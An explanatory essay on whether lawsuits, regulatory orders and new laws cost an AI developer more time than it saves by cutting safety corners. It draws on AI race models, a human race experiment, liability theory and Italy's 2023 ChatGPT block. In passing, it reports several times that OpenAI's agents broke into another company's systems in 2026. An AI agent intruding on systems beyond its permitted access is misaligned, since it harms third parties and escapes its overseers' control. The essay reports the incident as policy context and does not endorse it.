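# Regulatory and legal backlash as a delayed cost of cutting AI safety corners

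## What is legal backlash, and how can it slow an AI developer?

An AI developer that shortens its testing of a new model can release it weeks earlier. If the model then causes harm, or officials conclude that the company was careless, a regulator may block the product or a state may sue. That response usually comes months after the release, when the company has already sold the product and may be training the next one. Suppose a developer cuts testing from eight weeks to three, gaining five weeks. Seven months later, a court or regulator delays its work. Is the developer still ahead of where careful testing would have left it, and still ahead of its rivals?

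Researchers who study competition between AI companies tend to assume that developers can move faster by neglecting safety. In *To Regulate or Not*, a model of an idealised AI race by The Anh Han and colleagues that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, safe developers bear a cost while unsafe ones move faster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested such a race with human players and found that those who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Later penalties would shrink the advantage of being unsafe, and in some industries they seem to remove it. Drug companies compete hard to reach the market first, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that they rarely compete by lowering safety standards, because a company that cuts corners faces regulatory rejection, heavy liability and a ruined reputation. The same work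 found that AI had minimal approval processes and underdeveloped liability law.

Plaintiffs have begun to test AI developers' liability in court. When California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2026, at least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to its users (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Delay still weakens the threat of liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace to their source.

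### The terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability then available. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, defines the term more precisely. The bill's text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, applies it to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training.

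*Cutting a safety corner* means skipping, shortening or under-resourcing testing, safeguards, security or legal compliance to save time or money. The *time saved* is how much earlier the developer reaches a given model or release as a result.

*Backlash* is government action, litigation or political pressure that follows a harm or a lax practice. It can cause a *development delay*, which is time lost in training or researching new models. It can also cause a *loss of market access*, in which the company continues development but cannot offer a product in some country or to some users for a time, as when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Only a development delay directly postpones the next model, though news reports often call both a setback.

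*Relative delay* is the delay a developer suffers minus the delay that the same events cause its rivals. The lead that remains is then a subtraction:

lead kept = time saved − relative delay

The developer that gained five weeks keeps only one week of its lead if backlash halts its training for four weeks and its rivals lose nothing. If the same scandal also leads to new rules that delay the rivals by three weeks, the relative delay is one week and the developer keeps four weeks of its lead.

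Last, a *self-imposed pause* is a halt that a company orders itself, without a binding order from a government or court.

### Seven ways to lose time

**An order to stop serving a country** is among the fastest tools a government has. Officials can issue one within days of deciding that harm is occurring, although they may not decide this until months after the conduct. They can make non-binding demands just as quickly. In January 2026, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) announced a demand that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stop the creation of sexual images of people without their consent, the same week the state opened its investigation.

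Orders of this type affect sales but not training, partly because a regulator in Rome, for example, has power over what a company offers in Italy but very little over a data centre in Texas. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the general point that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond a single state.

Even an order from a developer's home government can leave its business mostly intact. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order took two new models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, offline three days after launch, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The forecasting company FutureSearch had expected Anthropic to have annual recurring revenue of about $93 billion in May 2027, and it kept that central estimate after the order. But it saw a greater risk of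 a very late stock-market listing, and moved the late end of its range from May 2027 to April 2028. A delayed listing is one way lost sales could eventually slow research, since a company that raises capital later may buy computing power later.

**Removal from app stores** is a narrower restriction because it mainly stops new downloads. Apple and Google can remove an app within days, either at a regulator's request or under their own rules. People who have already installed the app can generally keep using it, the website may stay open, and the developer can continue training its models.

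**An injunction** is a court order that makes a company do something or stop doing it, and it can apply to model training. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported. If a judge granted the first request, it could delay development, while the second would only lose the company a group of customers.

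Injunctions are slow, however, and courts grant them reluctantly. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, and the two sides spent part of the summer disputing which court should hear the case. *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on 10 September that a federal judge had returned it to the state courts. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the state requested a temporary injunction on 28 September. Almost four months had passed since the lawsuit was filed, and the court still had to rule on the request. California filed its suit about four months after the July incident that prompted it.

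The legal test explains some of the reluctance. A 2025 filing in a federal case against OpenAI (Docket Alarm, 2025) says that a party seeking an emergency order must clearly show that it is likely to win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. The filing quotes a ruling that courts use this power "only sparingly". A decision published by the Vermont Judiciary expresses the same caution, in the case of a man who feared that software updates would cut him off from four "autonomous presences". A state that wants to stop a model's training has to persuade a judge of much more than a past accident.

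**A fine or settlement** costs a company money and, depending on its finances, may also slow its work. It normally comes at the end of an investigation or lawsuit, often more than a year after the conduct. A settlement can also include promises, such as outside audits or age checks, which may take more working time than the payment does.

A dispute can **divert staff and computing power** as soon as it begins. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the Commerce Department's order. That was a small loss compared with months of answering investigators, though much of that work would fall to lawyers rather than to the people who train models.

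Computing power is easier to measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring of its own models requires extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to updating it). With a fixed stock of chips, inference that takes ten weeks unmonitored would take twelve with full monitoring. The effect on a whole training programme is smaller, because only part of the work is inference. Much of the delay for a careless company would also be work it had put off, since a careful rival that monitored its models from the start would have had the same overhead all along.

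**A self-imposed pause** directly affects training and can start within days, since the company needs nobody's permission. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 included a two-week stop to *reinforcement learning (RL) training*, the later stage in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. Rivals may lose time in the same period. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had halted the training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after incidents involving its own systems. Because the incidents were separate, Anthropic's halt does not strictly reduce OpenAI's relative delay, but it did keep OpenAI from falling behind Anthropic by the full length of OpenAI's pause.

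**A new law** is the slowest of the seven. SB 53 grew out of an earlier bill, SB 1047. California's governor vetoed that bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to propose an alternative, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it became law that September, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). A developer that cut a corner in early 2024 would have had nearly two years before these duties applied, and would probably have replaced the model by then. Laws can affect training or sales, depending on what they demand. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a model, but it doesn't stop training or sales or make the developer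 wait for a licence.

### When a fine is also a delay

A fine slows research only if money limits research. Suppose a developer would buy more computing power if it had more cash. If it spends *s* dollars a day on computing and has to pay a fine of *F* dollars, it loses at most *F/s* days' worth of computing. If it spends $100 million a day and is fined $1 billion, it loses at most ten days' worth. The same fine causes no delay if the developer has cash to spare and is waiting for chips, electricity or scarce researchers, or if investors replace the money.

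The largest developers are closer to the second situation. Florida is seeking damages, the surrender of gains and up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI (PPC Land, 2026). At that rate, a $1 billion penalty would take 100,000 violations. Anthropic is a developer of comparable size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read its share prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A billion dollars is less than 1% of that cash. Courts can award more, and a penalty in the tens of billions would take a much larger share.

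A fine that would barely affect a large company may use up a small developer's budget for its next model. But the small developer's losses are also capped, because it can't pay more than it has. A start-up with $50 million can lose at most $50 million, whether it causes $100 million or $10 billion in damage. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental cases that this weakens the incentive to take care.

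### Three causes of restriction

Restrictions on an AI company can have causes other than cutting corners on safety. News reports often merge three causes, and only one of them is relevant to whether a company benefits from being careless.

*Punishment for carelessness* is based on what the company did or failed to do. California is attempting it in its suit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The two sides are in effect arguing about the cause. If a careful developer would have had the same accident, then the legal consequences are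 a risk of building such models at all, and longer testing would not have prevented them.

*Restrictions based on nationality* depend on where a company or its customers are. Some of the bans on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were based on fear that the Chinese government could access users' data, and extra safety testing would not have lifted them. Export controls are also in this group, because they govern which foreigners may have a technology. The American order against Anthropic's models was an export control, and it came while the company was publicly disputing military use of Claude with the Department of War. Counting the order as a penalty for lax testing would require evidence that lax testing was the reason for it.

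*Ordinary compliance* falls on careful and careless companies alike, so it adds little to any company's delay relative to its competitors. Under SB 53, for example, frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If a developer skips these duties to save time and the state penalises it, the penalty is not ordinary compliance, because it punishes carelessness.

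A delay can have several causes. OpenAI said it slowed down in August 2026 both because its agents had broken into another company and because early evidence suggested that a coming model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. A developer with perfect safeguards might have slowed down for the second reason alone.

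## How likely and how long must a delay be to outweigh the time saved?

The subtraction in the previous section treats the delay as certain, but backlash may come late or never. A simple break-even rule takes that into account. It is plain arithmetic on the definitions above and comes from no published model. In terms of time, cutting the corner still pays when

time saved > chance of being caught × chance that the penalty lands in time × relative delay

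"Being caught" covers anything that sets off a delay, including an accident that leads a company to pause its own training. "In time" means before the milestone that matters to the company, such as the launch of its next model or its stock-market listing.

Suppose a developer saves 4 weeks and risks a relative delay of 6 weeks. Backlash outweighs the gain only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the chance that the penalty takes effect in time, exceeds 4/6, or two thirds. If both chances are 80%, their product is 64%, which is slightly too low and gives an average loss of 3.84 weeks. If the relative delay is only 3 weeks, backlash can't outweigh the gain, because the developer stays a week ahead even when punishment is certain.

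| Relative delay, with 4 weeks saved | Combined chance at which backlash cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | None |
| 6 weeks | 67% |
| 12 weeks | 33% |
| 26 weeks | 15% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a short delay outweighs the time saved only if it is very likely, while a half-year delay does so even if it is fairly unlikely. A penalty that also slows rivals causes a smaller relative delay, so it has to be even more likely.

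The rule uses averages, which suits a company whose advantage grows a little with every week of lead. It works less well if the winner takes everything. Suppose two developers are level, and one cuts a corner that saves 4 weeks but carries a 60% combined chance of a 6-week delay. It gains 0.4 weeks on average, but 60% of the time it finishes 2 weeks behind, so its chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%. If it had started 3 weeks behind, it would have lost the race by working carefully, and cutting the corner would give it a 40% chance of winning. A company that is behind therefore has more reason to gamble than one that is level.

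### A race that only speed can win

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled two developers racing for a single large prize, *B*. The work takes *W* rounds if done safely. In every round, each developer chooses to work safely, at cost *c* and speed 1, or unsafely, at no extra cost and speed *s* > 1. A developer who always works unsafely therefore finishes in *W/s* rounds. Each round also brings in revenue *b* from intermediate products, which the two developers split in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first wins *B*, and they share it if they tie.

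Unsafe work carries two risks. One is a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Its probability rises with the share of rounds in which the developer worked unsafely, reaching *p_r* if it never took precautions. The other is that people find out about the unsafe work, which happens with probability *p_fo* in each round and leaves the developer with no earnings for that round.

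The table gives the payoffs per round, before any disaster and without the prize. The last two columns use *c* = 1, *b* = 4 and *s* = 1.5, the values Han and colleagues chose for many of their calculations.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff per round | Never found out | Found out half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −c + b/2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −c + (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b | 0.6 | 1.8 |
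| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_fo) × s × b/(s + 1) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

A developer that is exposed therefore loses that round's revenue but none of its progress. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reuses the model and attributes the lost revenue to customers declining to adopt the product because of safety concerns, so the penalty is a loss of market access.

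This greatly affects who wins. With *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000, an unsafe developer finishes after about 67 rounds, when a safe rival still has a third of the work to do. Spread over those rounds, the prize is worth 150 per round, while revenue adds at most 2.4. If others exposed the unsafe developer in every round, its income would fall from 152.4 to 150 per round, or less than 2%, and it would still win. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version in which exposure also costs the developer its revenue in later rounds. For a short race the results were exactly the same, because the chance of winning the prize had not changed.

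In a short race, developers' behaviour depends on speed (*s*) and the risk of disaster (*p_r*). Developers as a group earn more if everyone works safely than if everyone works unsafely whenever *p_r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But developers in the model can also copy whichever strategy earns more, and safe work spreads reliably only when *p_r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. These shares add up to three halves for the unsafe developer and one half for the safe one, a ratio of 3 to 1.

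With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers would all do better if they all worked safely, yet unsafe work takes over. Shrinking the speed advantage does not fix this, because any lead wins the entire prize. A developer that saves four weeks on a year's project has an *s* of only about 1.08, and the thresholds become 8% and 69%.

The result changes if the race is very long. With a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so developers' choices depend on revenue. If nobody ever exposes unsafe work, safe work spreads only when the risk of disaster is above 64%. If others expose it half the time, safe work does better even with no risk of disaster. Its payoffs against the two types of rival, in the last column of the table, add up to 2.8, compared with 2.7 for unsafe work. The prospect of losing customers can therefore deter unsafe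 work by a developer that depends on its current products, but it has little effect on one that expects to win a much larger prize soon.

The model limits the loss from exposure to the revenue a developer was due, but a court can award more than that. Leaving disasters aside, unsafe work in the short race gains a developer about half the prize against either type of rival, so the expected penalty would have to be about that large to deter it through money alone. The model also leaves out development delays. Han and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure might increase *W*, the number of rounds needed to finish, but left this for later work.

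*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies penalties that reduce speed. In its model, a safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct to the authorities, but loses some speed itself. Unsafe work became much rarer between the two thresholds, especially when the penalty slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little. When the prize was large, even a penalty that stopped both developers completely favoured safe work across that whole range. But where the risk of disaster was low, effective penalties suppressed fast work that would have left developers better off.

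### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a shorter race of this kind. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played as a company racing against one other participant. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The payments for each round are shown in the "never found out" column above. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

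The company further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But if it had made unsafe choices, it might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The risk rose with its share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The size of that private risk made little difference. Participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, behaved more riskily than the other two by only about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task also didn't predict their choices.

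The frequent unsafe play at the 90% level greatly reduced players' earnings. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose the safe option would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose the unsafe option could expect about 7 each. But playing safe against a rival who is always unsafe earns only about 5, so a player who expects the other to choose the unsafe option has a small incentive to do the same.

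The data fit that logic fairly well, because the rival's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. In the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high after the rival had made one. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being consistently more reckless than others, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result was just short of statistical significance.

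The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the effect slightly reversed. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

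The experiment had no regulator, and a setback took away money rather than steps. People playing for a few pounds may also behave differently from a company's board. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a larger private risk is enough to make competitors careful, at least when each can see the other speeding up.

### Racing when a catastrophe would hurt everyone

The setbacks in the experiment hit one player at a time, but AI companies also face dangers that could ruin all of them at once. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examines why these shared dangers may not be a strong reason to slow down.

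In Gan's model, three companies develop AI through a "takeoff period". The period begins with systems that can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends with systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three, but arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

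In the main scenario, the racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a common rule set the same research share for every company to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months to finish and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much danger an extra month of delay has to remove before a company will accept it. For a racing company the threshold is

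*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers this comes to about 8.3% a month, measured as a reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up). The common rule accepts a month of delay for just 0.25%.

Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of the 8.3. Another 0.5 comes from each company counting only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

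That last figure is less informative than it looks, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The contest also matters more when the technology is more dangerous. Averaged over two methods of calculation, it explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule when racing carries a 75% risk, and 44% when the risk is 25%.

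The model contains no courts or regulators, but it suggests that backlash would have to slow the careless company relative to its competitors to reduce the reward for getting ahead. A danger that falls equally on every company causes no relative delay, so it leaves that reward intact.

A small lead is also worth much less here than in the race Han and colleagues described. A company one month ahead of two level rivals has about a 35% chance of winning the prize, against 33% if all three are level. A one-year lead raises the chance to 55%. If real competition is closer to this than to Han and colleagues' race, average weeks gained and lost are a reasonable guide, and the break-even rule works well.

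In the model, a company that holds back alone lowers the probability of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as the common rule would. If it cuts its research to the level of that rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability falls from 75% to 57%. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners even if all would prefer to put safety first.

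### Why the threat of damages can fail

In principle, the law can change these incentives by making companies pay for the harm they cause. A company that expected to pay for all of it would take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. In practice, companies often expect to pay much less than the full cost of the harm.

One reason is that some companies are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for all the harm they might cause, a problem Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a $30 million test would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The test would prevent $100 million of expected harm, far more than it costs. But a company with only $1 billion to lose would reduce its own expected losses by just $10 million, so it has a financial reason to skip the test. Shavell (2005) adds that parties with too few assets also engage in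 risky activities too often, and considers minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance as remedies.

The biggest AI developers can pay for a lot of harm. A company with the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand could pay a $10 billion judgment in full, so the test would be worth paying for. But it couldn't cover harm that runs into trillions of dollars, so liability would again give it too little reason to take care. An essay in Lawfare applies Shavell's argument to frontier developers in this way, and points out that victims bear whatever the company can't pay.

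One possible answer, published in Noema, is to award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. This would work only if smaller accidents came first and courts could judge how close each one came to being far worse.

A low chance of being caught weakens deterrence even for a rich company. If victims can trace their harm to the developer and win in one case out of five, the developer expects to pay only a fifth of the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue that economists should distinguish this problem from insolvency, since earlier work often conflated the two. Multiplying damages by five would in theory offset a one-in-five chance of being caught, but it wouldn't add any deterrence for a company that already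 can't pay.

Long delays also reduce the threat. A $1 billion judgment due in five years is worth about $620 million today to a company that discounts the future at 10% a year. That reduction is moderate, and interest on the award could offset it. The effect on a race can be far larger. If the milestone that matters is one year away and the judgment takes five, a company might still fear the judgment, but the penalty has no chance of arriving in time to take away its lead. The right-hand side of the break-even rule is then zero.

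### The case that safety pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how ordinary commercial pressures could reward careful companies. Customers who prefer safer products will avoid dangerous ones or pay less for them. A company that releases something unsafe also damages its reputation and may face lawsuits or burdensome new rules. If it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, it should count those future losses when deciding how much to test.

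They think the same pressures explain why drug companies are cautious. They also question whether being first is always so valuable. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about the rules, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first.

The argument depends on several assumptions, and Askell and colleagues doubt that all of them hold for AI. The company must know how safe its product is. Customers must know this too, before they buy or at least after the first failures, and act on it. Even the developer of a complex AI model may be overconfident about its safety. Regulators need similar knowledge, or they will be too strict with some products and too lenient with others.

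For a delay to outweigh the time saved, the company that caused the harm must also bear the consequences. Customers can leave, but many of the people an AI system harms may never have been customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, the victim could not make OpenAI pay through market pressure alone. Liability law can make a company pay if the harm can be traced to it and it can afford the damages.

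Legal scholars disagree about how far liability can make AI developers more careful. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence law, under which a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that harms from AI will probably be traceable enough, though not perfectly, for liability to suit them better than a tax on risk. A Lawfare essay argues that lawsuits have an important but secondary role, and that regulation would probably be the better choice if only one were possible. All three positions are compatible with lawsuits making companies somewhat more careful, but they differ on whether that is enough when the harm could be enormous.

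Whether a company loses time overall depends most on whether it has a long future in which to suffer the consequences. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a perpetual race. In that case, a penalty that arrives too late to affect one model will still delay the next, so the chance that it arrives in time to cause a delay is close to 100%. But they also consider that a single advance could put one company years ahead of the rest. Market pressure and liability might then do little to encourage safety, because the company could secure its advantage before customers or courts had time to respond.

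## What did Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT cost OpenAI?

In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy (the Garante), forced ChatGPT out of the country for four weeks under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court annulled the fine. OpenAI had cut corners on legal compliance rather than on testing its models, but the case shows that a regulator can act quickly, that a penalty can follow slowly, and that both may have little effect on a developer's research.

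### From the leak to the return of service

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. OpenAI traced the bug to open-source software and fixed it the same day. It warned 440 people in Italy that the bug might have exposed their data, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine.

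The leak was small, but it led the Garante to examine how OpenAI handled personal data in general. On 30 March, the authority's president issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order cited four main problems, largely unrelated to the bug. OpenAI had not properly told users, or the many other people whose data it had gathered from the web, what it was doing with their information. It had shown no legal basis for training models on that data. The GDPR requires one from a short list, such as a person's consent, a contract, or the company's "legitimate interest". ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI also didn't check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13.

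The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy and offering to cooperate. OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. It asked for a meeting on 3 April, and its top managers spoke to the Garante by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the block as soon as OpenAI met the first seven, which were due by 30 April.

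OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the regulators' privacy demands, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day (Chan (2023), in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). The block lasted 28 days, counting from 31 March, when OpenAI cut off access. OpenAI learned exactly what it had to do after 11 days and did the required work in the remaining 17.

### What OpenAI had to change

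| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | 30 April | Published a new notice in its privacy policy and help centre |
| Let people object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added an online form for Europeans |
| Let people correct false information about them, or erase it | 30 April | Took requests by form and email, and continued research on correction |
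| Show the privacy notice before sign-up, and to existing users at their next login | 30 April | Added links and a pop-up window |
| Stop relying on a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users keep their conversations out of training | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| Ask users their age | 30 April | Refused accounts to under-13s and asked teenagers to confirm parental consent |
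| Plan a system to verify ages | 31 May, in use by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and newspaper notices without prior agreement |

Meeting the conditions was mostly work for lawyers and web developers. None of them required OpenAI to retrain a model, withdraw one or stop training the next. Correcting false statements about people was the hardest technically, because a language model doesn't keep a separate entry on each person for an engineer to edit. OpenAI told the Garante that where it couldn't correct an error, it kept the personal information out of ChatGPT's answers.

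OpenAI had also begun some of the work before the order. It told the Garante that it had offered an opt-out form since February 2023. On 11 January, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, its lawyers started to document the legal basis for training, and they finished a first draft on 24 February.

The dispute centred on when OpenAI had to comply with the GDPR. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, had not expected a mass-market product, and came under the GDPR only when Europeans began to use it. The Garante Privacy replied that a company must comply before it processes people's data, whether or not its product turns out to be popular. It called OpenAI's negligence serious because the company had launched a worldwide service without even minimal compliance measures. The authority also counted against OpenAI the competitive advantage it had gained from the violations,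 but didn't estimate how large that advantage was.

### A fine that didn't last

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, decided on the fine on 2 November and announced it on 20 December, 21 months after the leak.

The €15 million fine had three parts. The largest, €9 million, was for the missing legal basis, the poor information and the lack of age checks. Another €320,000, about 2% of the total, was for failing to notify the Garante of the leak that began the case. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the information campaign. OpenAI had arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in one newspaper and bought notices in two, but the Garante had not approved the content and thought the campaign would reach too few people.

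The total came to less than six days of OpenAI's 2023 revenue, or 1.58% of the $1.03 billion given in the decision. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

OpenAI challenged both penalties. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Court of Rome suspended the fine on 21 March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. OpenAI's appeal had automatically put the order for a campaign on hold. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the entire decision and declared the guarantee void. OpenAI paid for the guarantee and its lawyers, but not the €15 million fine.

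The court ruled for OpenAI based only on the first of its ten objections, that the Garante no longer had authority over the case. It didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Italy could issue its emergency order alone because OpenAI had no base in the EU when it launched ChatGPT. Under an EU rule known as the *one-stop shop*, a company that handles personal data in several EU countries normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main European base. A company with no base in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it.

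OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak, although it says it was already preparing to do so. Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024. The Italian proceedings were under way by then, but the Garante did not reach a decision until more than eight months later.

The Garante argued that Ireland's becoming the lead authority on 15 February 2024 affected only continuing violations. It had sent Ireland the problem of ChatGPT's false statements about people, which OpenAI had not yet solved, and kept the violations it considered complete before that date. The court rejected this division, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the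 old one has already made its final decision. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court thought it illogical to make jurisdiction depend on the type of violation, since a judge would then have to examine the merits just to find out who could hear the case.

If the Garante had finished before 15 February 2024, the Irish recognition would not have removed the case from its jurisdiction. Under the break-even rule, a penalty counts only if it comes in time, and this one came too late even to be valid.

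The allegations are still open, and Ireland can pursue them. When the judgment came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal. A new penalty is possible, but OpenAI probably has little reason to fear one soon. PPC Land quotes the privacy campaign group noyb as saying that Ireland had collected 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies. Many of those fines were under appeal, so the figure reflects slow courts as well as the regulator's choices.

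### The Replika fine

In April 2025, the Garante also fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It had ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023, eight weeks before it acted against OpenAI, and its objections in both cases included a missing legal basis and the lack of age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore too broad when it calls the OpenAI decision the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the period when generative AI reached the public.

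The same article also claims, more narrowly, that no other European authority has published a final decision on violations from ChatGPT's launch period. The Replika fine doesn't contradict this. Spain, Poland, France and several German states all opened investigations in 2023. According to the Court of Rome, other authorities investigating OpenAI passed their files to Ireland once it became the lead authority. Italy issued both fines and was unusually willing to act.

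### What the block cost Italians

Two groups of economists used the block as a natural experiment because it was sudden and covered one country. Both measured the losses of people and companies in Italy, not OpenAI's.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in activity in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same days, to remove the effect of anything that affected all three equally. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered.

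That figure was based on releases, or finished versions of a program, which the average user published on only 2.4% of days. It also applied only to users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change.

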